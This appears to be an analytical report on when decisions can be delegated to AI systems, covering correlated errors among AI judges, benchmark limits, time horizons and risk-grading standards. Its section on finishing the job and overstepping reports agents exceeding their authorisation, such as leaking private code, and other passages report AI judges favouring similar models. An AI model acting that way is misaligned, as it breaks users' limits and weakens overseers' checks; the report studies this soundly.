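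Some of the 0.77 correlation comes from the events themselves. Two forecasters who independently estimate 70% will both be wrong by 70 points if the event doesn't happen. So the correlation overstates how much the models share faulty reasoning.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, the community's forecasts moved towards the models', but this shift was explained by both moving towards the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out a modest influence. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

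### Models that check other models

If a model grades answers without an answer key, it will mark a wrong answer as right whenever it would give the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as an error.

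Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far this favouritism extends. High accuracy alone makes models look alike: two independent models with 90% accuracy will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The researchers therefore used a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

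All nine AI models tested as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The link between similarity and score remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, but it is still a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes.

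Self-review can still catch many flaws that a model failed to avoid while writing. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers had models review 89 pieces of their own code with proven security flaws. The models identified 70 as vulnerable and missed 19, or 21%. These figures cover only flawed code, so a reviewer that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

A reviewing model from another company may catch errors that a model misses in its own work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by a Claude model (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different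 model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The study is small, and some of its records are of uncertain quality.

Some errors get past every model available. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a test using the medical coding rule that codes for the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, may never be the principal diagnosis. Four AI reviewers each had five chances to notice a violation of this rule, and none did. Two of the four were built on Anthropic models, so the panel was less varied than it looked. A short program containing the rule would catch every violation, because it doesn't depend on what a language model learned.

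### What unanimous agreement is worth

Judges that tend to make the same mistakes can be unanimous and wrong, yet people tend to trust a unanimous panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli scored their answers against the majority opinion of 100 people.

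The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 sentence pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

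The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. An organisation can use the best judge instead of a panel only if it has enough cases with known answers to identify that judge.

Agreement among repeated answers from one model is even weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a medical system that produces eight answers to each question and stops deliberating when all eight agree. On a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed immediately on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them, or 13.4%. On a harder, expert-level set, 79% of such unanimous answers were wrong. The main model was small, with about 8 billion parameters, so stronger models would probably make fewer of these errors.

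A safeguard that makes a model abstain when its two answers differ cannot catch a misconception that produces the same answer every time.

The researchers also had their software search for evidence against the unanimous answer and ask the model again. Depending on the test, the model changed 14% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones, so outside evidence exposed some shared misconceptions but not most of them. When the researchers combined this with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, the system could answer a little over half of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0%.

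### Finding checkers that fail differently

Adding more copies of a model improves accuracy very little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers was true. The errors of ten copies correlated at about 0.70. The market price pointed to the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%. Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 40 did not improve accuracy.

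Across four model families, errors correlated at 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models, so mixing models helped somewhat. Ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent agents at a correlation of 0.40, compared with 1.4 at 0.68. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. The questions came from a benchmark about popular misconceptions, so the results may overstate how often models fail together.

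The cause of the correlation is less certain. Begin and colleagues attribute much of it to preference training, in which developers train a model to produce the kind of answer that people or other models prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. When Hossain and colleagues gave three small models brief preference training, the correlation fell by 0.02. The results are compatible, because the first experiment compared copies of the same model, while the second mostly compared different models and used much less training. But neither shows why models from separate companies share so many errors.

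A more varied panel is not always more accurate. In the table above, adding five weak judges to the six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges, yet GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better by themselves. A low average correlation can also hide a group of judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key on cases where judges with a strong bias towards an answer's position favoured the same response. The average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable.

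In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared failures from ordinary text. They compressed answers from pairs of models, both separately and together. If two texts follow similar patterns, the pair compressed together takes up little more space than one text compressed alone. They corrected for character frequency, then compared the results with errors on ten benchmarks.

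Among 38 models, the pairs with the most different patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. This association was weak but had the same direction on all ten benchmarks. Differences in the meaning of the answers showed no such trend. Comparing patterns may help an organisation choose which models to try together.

The surest method is to give both systems the same cases with known answers and count how often both fail on the same case. If each misses 5% of errors, a test with 1,000 planted errors should produce two or three joint misses if the misses are independent and about 26 if their correlation is 0.5, a difference large enough to show up even in a rough test.

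### The case for using one system

Using one system everywhere also has advantages. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend it mainly in the context of hiring. A shared algorithm treats similar applicants consistently. It may also make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the results depend on one ranking instead of the interaction of many.

Critics worry that if firms share a hiring algorithm, the same people will be shut out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one whether firms use one algorithm or many. With a shared algorithm, the applicant ranked second loses the first job but gets the next once the top applicant is hired. An applicant whom every firm ranks second may never get an offer if the firms use different algorithms and each has a different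 favourite.

Kim and colleagues simulated both sides of this dispute. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to select the top quarter of applicants for interviews, around 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had selected applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, however. When the simulation filled a fixed number of jobs, hired applicants got jobs they preferred more if all firms used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them.

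The reply about exclusion holds only if the number of places is fixed, and many delegated decisions have no such limit. If every bank's software wrongly identifies a customer as a fraudster, nobody else gains an account, and the total number of errors has no fixed limit. Hedden and Raghavan also accept that varied algorithms can collectively use more information than one algorithm of similar quality. An organisation could combine several algorithms into a single shared one, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

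A shared system also lets one correction reach every copy. Suppose 700 hospitals use the same diagnostic software, and a rare fault causes one error a year at each. No hospital would see a pattern, but a supplier that collected every report would see about two errors a day and could correct the fault everywhere. Driverless fleets that share one driving system can benefit in the same way. This works only if someone notices and reports the errors, and if the harm builds up slowly enough for a correction to matter. If the fault strikes all 700 hospitals in the same hour, the correction comes too late. An update can also introduce a new fault everywhere at once.

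An organization can apply the same decision rule everywhere for consistency and still use checks that don't share the rule's weaknesses. For example, an insurer can run one claims system in every branch and check it with payment limits, fixed rules and a sample of claims that staff decide without seeing the system's output.

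## Whether a high benchmark score is enough

Measuring how often a system's errors coincide, or how many of them staff would catch, takes planted errors, good records and time. A benchmark score is available immediately, so people often use it to claim that a system can be trusted with a real decision.

There is a serious argument that a high benchmark score is enough. A benchmark is a sample of tasks with known answers, so a system's score estimates how often it would succeed on real cases. The more often it succeeds, the less harm it does on average. If it succeeds more often than the people who currently decide, keeping them in charge causes errors that the system would have avoided. In medicine, those errors harm patients, so anyone who would withhold the decision from the system has to explain why patients should bear that harm.

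### A system that outscored doctors

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is software that makes a language model work through a medical case step by step. Microsoft's researchers published its results in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% of cases when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they could not. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

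*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test in an earlier version of the study. The system or physician starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what a clinician could learn from each request. If the published case does not mention a requested test, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was off track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers and flagged eight as potentially problematic.

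Another model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one. Physicians independently graded a sample of diagnoses and mostly agreed with the judge. When they disagreed, the judge had usually been too strict. The test is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam because deciding what to ask is a large part of diagnosing a patient.

The AI system's advantage in accuracy depends on whether the physicians can look things up. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced an accuracy more than four times that of physicians. In the 2026 results, the ratio is 3.8 when physicians work without reference materials and 2.3 when they can use them, as they can in a clinic.

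Microsoft's latest announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), claims less than its title suggests. In the earlier version, the researchers wrote that their work brings AI diagnosis "closer to clinical utility". The 2026 results come from simulated cases and do not cover treatment or patients' health. They compare the system with individual physicians, not with teams of specialists, who often handle cases this hard. Microsoft's next step is a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

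Like MAI-DxO, OpenAI's o1 model has outscored physicians. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in which it did so on a range of tasks, including real emergency department cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), apparently about the same study, gives scores of 67% for the model and 55% for physicians. epocrates still advises clinicians to use such models as a second opinion until researchers have tested them on new patients.

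### Whether the score carries over to real cases

A score predicts performance on real cases only if those cases resemble the ones in the benchmark. All 304 journal cases end in a published diagnosis, so the 83% does not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who has none. The gatekeeper also answers questions in clinical language, whereas a frightened patient may forget things or describe them badly. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, and the system also led there, by 33 percentage points, so its advantage probably extends beyond rare cases.

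A model that does one part of a job well may not do another part well. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. A doctor uses that list to decide which tests to order.

A system can also fail on a question that it has already answered correctly. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time it answers a question, and the tries are independent, it would be right on all five of five tries for about 86% of questions. The 97% figure is the better estimate for someone who asks once, but the lower figure matters more to a company that will meet the same questions repeatedly, because many more than 3% of them will eventually produce an error.

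Repeating a test can separate models that look alike after one run. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that the first-run scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol on 25 engineering problems were too close to tell apart with confidence. Over three runs, Astra solved all 25 problems every time, but there were only 16 that Sol solved all three times.

Benchmarks also contain mistakes. τ-bench tests agents on simulated customer service requests, such as changing a flight. Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and colleagues had earlier found errors in 24 of the benchmark's original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. An agent could lose points for handling one of these tasks correctly.

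The flawed tasks made agents look worse than they were. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 sound tasks, accuracy and calibration both rose significantly. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Mistakes of this kind also limit what a very high score can mean. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model with perfect knowledge of physics would score only about 84% on the 99 questions, and a higher score would suggest that the model had seen the answer key. The reviewers selected questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may differ in the rest of the benchmark.

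*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* requires any claim that a system is reliable to include a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the system will work, and evidence from those conditions. A benchmark score provides some of the evidence, but a company has to define failure and describe the conditions itself. Even a sound score applies only to the system that was tested. If the company changes the model, its instructions or its tools, the old evidence may no longer be valid, and the company has to retest whatever the change affects.

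### Whether a higher success rate means less harm

If MAI-DxO's scores carried over to a hospital, it would be wrong in 17% of the hardest cases, while physicians with reference materials would be wrong in 64%. The system would do more harm than the physicians only if its average error were at least 3.8 times as harmful as theirs.

A gap of that size is possible. In the earlier two-system example, System A's average error cost about 13 times as much as System B's (802 versus 59.5), only because people caught more of System B's errors. Nobody has measured how often hospital staff would catch MAI-DxO's errors compared with a colleague's. Without that figure, we can't tell from the scores whether the system or the colleague would do more harm, but with a lead this large, the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks the system's errors would be that much worse.

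The test's ratings included some information about harm. In the 2025 version, the judge rated each diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 meant that treatment would remain largely unchanged, a 3 meant an error serious enough to change the tests or the prognosis, and a 1 meant a diagnosis likely to lead to harmful care. The researchers counted 4 and 5 as correct and everything else as wrong, so the accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the wrong diagnoses were likely to lead to harmful care.

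Rabanser and colleagues tested whether accuracy and other desirable properties improve together. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured them with twelve metrics. The table gives the main ones and the trend in recent models.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | Trend in recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use similar actions and consume similar resources | Little improvement |
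| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and rephrased instructions | Most models cope well with faults and formats, but many still stumble over rephrasing |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score | Calibration clearly better, discrimination better on only one of two benchmarks |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are | Fewer violations |

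Two agents with the same accuracy can score differently on the metric for consistent outcomes. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average across all tasks. Suppose two agents are both 60% accurate. If one always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, it scores 1. If the other succeeds in three runs out of five on every task, it scores 0.04.

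An organisation can learn which tasks the consistent agent fails and give those to a person. If a review costs 20 and an error costs 1,000, it would pay an average of 8 per decision, assuming reviewers make no mistakes. The inconsistent agent could fail on any task, so a person would have to review everything, at 20 per decision.

Consistency can be a drawback. If a model repeats the same error, any check that compares two of its answers will miss it. Rabanser and colleagues also accept that people may not want consistency from every agent, such as one they use to generate ideas.

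The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. A language model rated severity as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, always with medium severity, therefore gets the same score, 0.95, as one that breaks a rule in 5% of tasks, always with high severity.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and work with files. Each model tried every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, or made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

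Over these two years, models became substantially more accurate, but their overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved before. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to approach a task.

The results were better for calibration and rule-keeping. The most capable model from each company also broke the fewest rules, and most remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence, did not improve noticeably on GAIA, and some of the newest models did worse. A model needs discrimination to choose which cases to pass to a person, so a company can't assume that a more accurate model will choose them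 better.

The study covered only 26 tasks, used a single way of turning a model into an agent on each benchmark, and tested no models newer than GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries, which are behind today's best. Its metrics also leave out much of what determines harm, including whether anyone would notice an error, whether anyone could undo it, and what the repair would cost.

### Finishing the job and overstepping

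An agent can complete a task correctly and still do something its user never allowed. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to work out why a program won't compile and lets it read an online forum. The agent posts some of the programmer's private code in a reply, then reports the right fix. A benchmark that scored only the fix would count this as a success. The programmer also has little reason to look for a problem, so the leak may go unnoticed.

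Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions and turned them into 286 tasks. Each task listed the outcomes that counted as completion and the actions that counted as overstepping. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and with three kinds of agent software, which makes 24 combinations and 6,864 runs.

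Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate was 19.1% among the runs in which they completed the task and about 20% among the others, so completing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authority. The combinations with higher completion rates did not overstep less (*p* = 0.99 for a correlation). GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of tasks, but with the same agent software and high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 10.5% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 26.6%.

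Overall, agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). They were also about as likely to overstep when the action would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%), a difference that could be due to chance. They overstepped more under ordinary pressures than when an attacker had planted instructions for them, so training against attacks is unlikely to solve the whole problem.

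Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Consulting may not have caused the difference, because a cautious agent may both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user always answered and never approved an overstep, whereas the people in Yan's experiment approved many.

Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from cases that had gone wrong and deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. The figure could also be too low for these tasks, because it counts only the oversteps on each task's list. The more important result is that overstepping was independent of completion, though this rests on four models and fairly short tasks. A company that wants to know how often an agent will exceed its authority has to measure that directly.

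### What a time horizon implies about reliability

Some of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress use a success rate of only 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), of the evaluator METR, introduced one of them, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. The best model in the paper, from early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and later models have longer ones.

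Few people would delegate an important decision to a system that fails half the time, so they need to know how long a task can be if it has to succeed more often. One simple assumption gives an answer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours, a figure chosen for illustration, and the same chance of failing in every hour of a task, however long the task is and whatever it involves. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then:

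chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/27)

| Required chance of success | Longest task, if the chance of failure per hour is constant |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

By this calculation, a model that can do half of the tasks that take a person most of a working week is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 23 minutes. The accuracy of that figure depends on the assumption behind the calculation.

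Some evidence supports the assumption. Toby Ord (2025) found in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* that a constant failure rate could explain METR's early results well. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often fail on tasks they have previously solved, which also fits the assumption because it suggests that chance affects whether a run succeeds.

Other evidence suggests that the 23 minutes may be too long. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was roughly five times shorter than at 50%, while a constant failure rate predicts only about three times shorter. If the model in the example followed the pattern they found, extending METR's type of curve to 99% would give about 8 minutes. This too is a rough extrapolation, since a small change in the curve's shape has a large effect so far from the data.

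Failures may also be more likely near the start of a task. If the failure rate were constant and half of all runs succeeded, the first error in a failed run would typically come about 40% of the way through. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues report, it came at about 20%. This is weak evidence, because a constant rate would also produce errors this early if nearly all runs failed.

The assumption also ignores differences between tasks of the same length. A model that averages 50% on 27-hour tasks may nearly always succeed at one kind and nearly always fail at another, and a company that does only the first kind can delegate whole tasks. GPT-6 Sol's results suggest such differences, since it solved 16 of the 25 engineering problems in every run and was less dependable on the other nine. The 23-minute figure is therefore most useful as a warning to someone who knows a model's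 time horizon but nothing about how it does on their own work.

Showing that a model is 99% reliable is difficult. To be 95% sure that it fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs to see it complete about 300 tasks without a failure. Nearly all of those tasks must also have correct answer keys, which was far from true of τ-bench.

### When accuracy is enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the objection that enough accuracy makes the other properties stop mattering holds only in the limit of perfect accuracy. They accept that an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can safely be certain of everything.

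That reply is too strict if the aim is to reduce expected cost. At an accuracy of about 99.3%, System A, whose reviewers caught only 20% of its errors, would cost the same as System B. Above that accuracy, System A would be the better choice even if nothing else improved. Low-stakes decisions require even less accuracy, and a good score on realistic cases may be all an organisation needs.

The accuracy a system needs rises quickly with the harm an error can do. If an uncaught error by System A did 1,000,000 in harm instead of 1,000, System A could make only about seven errors per million decisions before it cost more than System B does now. Demonstrating such a low rate would take about 400,000 test cases without an error. A benchmark of a few hundred tasks cannot do that, even with a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on 25 engineering problems is consistent with a failure rate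 of up to about 11% on similar problems.

Capability is also improving fast. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, and with a constant failure rate per hour, the length of tasks that models complete 99% of the time would grow from 23 minutes to 27 hours in about three and a half years. Neither the pace nor the constant failure rate is certain, but a company that rejects a system as unreliable today has good reason to test its successors.

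### What better models and better benchmarks can change

Several properties that accuracy doesn't measure improve as models become more capable. The newer models in Rabanser and colleagues' study were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, and reasoning models were generally more reliable than others. The researchers suggest that developers may have deliberately trained for calibration and safety, though companies don't publish enough about their methods to confirm this. If so, consistency and discrimination may not have improved only because developers haven't yet prioritized them.

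Other properties depend mostly on where and how the model is used. A more capable model's actions are no easier to undo, and people may catch a smaller share of its errors.

Benchmarks can improve by measuring more than accuracy. MAI-DxO's benchmark records both a system's accuracy and the estimated cost of the tests it orders, and the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues scores completion and overstepping separately. Rabanser and colleagues recommend running every task several times, varying the wording and the environment, and repeating the whole test at intervals. An organisation could then set a minimum for each property it needs before moving an agent from a trial to live work. Rabanser and colleagues warn that, as with any score, developers may learn to score well on the new metrics without fixing the underlying failures.

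Even a very good benchmark tests only the system, not the organisation that uses it. An organisation still has to plant errors to learn how many its staff would catch. It can learn how the system does on live cases by running it without acting on its output. Records of real use are better still where they exist, as they do for driverless cars.

In Microsoft's planned hospital study, patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. This should show whether the system's accuracy carries over from simulated cases to real patients, but not what consequences its errors would have. Measuring those would require a study in which physicians see the system's diagnoses and researchers count how many of the wrong ones the physicians reject.

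## Weighing the five properties against each other

Few systems do well on all five properties, so an organisation that has measured each one still has to combine the results. It can choose the arrangement with the lowest expected loss, require a minimum on every property, or let the weakest property determine how much it delegates.

### Three ways to combine the results

An organisation can weigh the five properties by minimising expected loss, which uses everything it knows. A strength in one property then offsets a weakness in another by exactly the amount it reduces that loss. The organisation can apply the same calculation to the people who would otherwise decide.

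The method goes wrong when a rare loss is too large to absorb. Suppose a company with 10 million in reserve delegates its payments to an agent. This saves 2 million a year, which the company pays out to its owners. Each year there is a 10% chance that a fault affects every payment at once and costs 15 million. The average gain is 0.5 million a year, so delegation looks worthwhile, but the company has a 65% chance of going bankrupt within ten years. The result also depends heavily on the estimated chance of a fault. If the true chance is 15%, the average gain becomes a loss of 0.25 million a year, and a few years of records are not enough to distinguish 10% from 15%.

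If each property has its own minimum, nobody has to convert money and injuries into a common unit, and high accuracy can't make up for the fact that nobody can recall a payment. Staff can also test the system against each minimum separately before it goes live.

But minimums can reject the better system. Suppose a company requires its reviewers to catch at least 80% of a system's errors. System E makes one error per 1,000 decisions, and reviewers catch 75% of its errors. System F makes 100 errors per 1,000 decisions, and reviewers catch 80% of them. The company accepts System F, which lets through 20 errors per 1,000 decisions, and rejects System E, which lets through 0.25. If no system meets the minimums, the work goes to people, who might not meet them either.

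If the weakest property determines how much to delegate, the answer is a matter of degree rather than yes or no. An agent whose only weakness is that its payments can't be reversed could act alone on everything else and wait for approval before paying. Waghmare and Sufi's scale applies the same rule within one property, classifying each action by its least recoverable effect.

Limiting delegation according to the weakest property fails for emergency braking. Reversibility is the weakest property there, because nobody can undo the collision if a car brakes for no reason and another car hits it from behind. The rule would therefore require a person to approve the braking first, but the car would hit whatever was in front of it before the person could respond. Reducing delegation helps only if a person can do something useful in the time available.

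The three approaches work better together than alone. An organisation can first rule out any arrangement that risks a loss the organisation could not survive or has no right to impose on others, and then choose the cheapest of the rest. It can also use the weakest property to help decide which safeguard to add next.

### What safety engineers multiply and add

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing the ways a product or process could fail and deciding which to deal with first. A team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, where 10 means people are very unlikely to notice it. Traditionally, the team multiplies the three scores. A rare, easily detected failure that could kill someone might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. A nuisance that is more common and harder to detect might score 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 and get attention first.

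The expected-cost formula also multiplies its inputs, but those inputs are real quantities. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) point out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that FMEA scores are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose the deadly failure happens once in a million uses, escapes detection 5% of the time and does harm worth 10 million. Its expected harm is 0.50 per use. If the nuisance happens once in 2,000 uses, escapes detection half the time and does harm worth 20, its expected harm is 0.005 per use. The deadly failure then has 100 times the expected harm of the nuisance, despite its lower FMEA score.

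No method of combining scores can weigh a failure that nobody listed. Shebl and colleagues also compared two hospital teams' analyses of how staff used two antibiotics with the hospitals' own incident reports. Neither team had listed omitted doses, which accounted for 7 of the 22 relevant incidents.

Engineers have long known that multiplication can bury a catastrophe. According to Quality Digest (2020), the older method already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total. In 2019, American and German car industry bodies published a handbook that replaces the total with a lookup table called Action Priority. The table gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, reproduces it in compact form, from which one can read off these results:

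| Failure | Severity, occurrence, detection | Product | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly, fairly common, easy to detect | 10, 6, 2 | 120 | High |
| Barely noticeable, fairly common, very hard to detect | 2, 6, 10 | 120 | Low |
| Deadly, rare, easy to detect | 10, 2, 2 | 40 | Low |
| Nuisance, more common, harder to detect | 2, 5, 5 | 50 | Low |
| Deadly, rare, hard to detect | 10, 2, 7 | 140 | High |
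| Deadly, thought nearly impossible, very hard to detect | 10, 1, 10 | 100 | Low |

The lookup table separates the first two failures, which have the same product. It only partly solves the problem of the catastrophe and the nuisance, because it puts both in the lowest class, where the handbook requires no action. The older severity rule would have required attention to the catastrophe.

The last row has a different weakness. An occurrence score of 1 always gives a low priority, so the priority may be too low if the team is wrong that the failure almost never happens. In the hospital study, teams' estimates of how often failures happened bore little relation to how often staff reported them, although staff probably don't report every incident.

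Some hospitals still multiply the ratings together. *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization on Optimizing Microbiological Specimen* describes a convention of requiring action when the product exceeds 125, and adds Action Priority to make up for the product's limits. The deadly failure in the first row would score just under 125, so the convention alone would not require action on it.

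Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, engineers rate a hazard on different factors: severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) and controllability. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* gives the grid that turns these ratings into a level from A to D, with D bringing the strictest requirements. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. The current edition of the relevant part is *Road vehicles* (2018), which ISO has marked for revision.

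The grid is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. One step of controllability can therefore offset one step of severity, even when the hazard is deadly.

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that controllability means control by the driver. A potentially fatal fault in a very common situation is rated ASIL B if drivers could easily control it and ASIL D if they could hardly control it at all. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel, so the argument for B no longer applies. When delegation removes a safeguard that an earlier safety rating relied on, the organisation has to redo the rating.

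### How Canada and the European Union grade decisions

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts the federal government's automated decision systems into four levels. In the text available in April 2024, the effects of Level I decisions were often "reversible and brief", and those of Level IV decisions were "irreversible and perpetual". A system could decide by itself at Levels I and II, but a person had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

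The Secretariat has since updated the directive, according to IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List*. A draft of the changes, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the scale of reversibility and the rule about final decisions, and added the risks of the system's context and data to the description of each level.

Departments determine a system's level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire. The May 2026 version has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. The questions about impact, which include reversibility and duration, are worth up to 52 points, slightly fewer than the questions about data. The level depends on the total as a percentage of 169.

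Because the points are added, low scores elsewhere can hide a severe and permanent effect. A system with all 52 points for impact and none for anything else would score 31%, which is Level II. A real system would score some points elsewhere, but it would need about 34 of them to reach Level III.

Two scoring rules make this more likely. A department whose safeguards earn at least 80% of the available mitigation points can deduct 15% from the risk score, which would take a system from 55% (Level III) to about 47% (Level II). Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the correct one, so a department that doesn't know whether it can reverse a decision gets a lower risk score than one that knows it can't.

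*Article 7* of the EU AI Act sets out what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use to one of the law's lists of high-risk systems, which must meet stricter requirements. The article does not assign weights to these considerations. The list omits accuracy but includes how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, how many people it could harm, whether those people can opt out, and how large and likely the benefits are.

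The Commission must also consider how easily someone can correct or reverse an outcome. The law leaves no room for weighing when an outcome harms health, safety or fundamental rights, because such an outcome never counts as easy to reverse, whatever technical means are available. A company can't argue, for example, that an appeals process makes a wrong decision about someone's medical care harmless.

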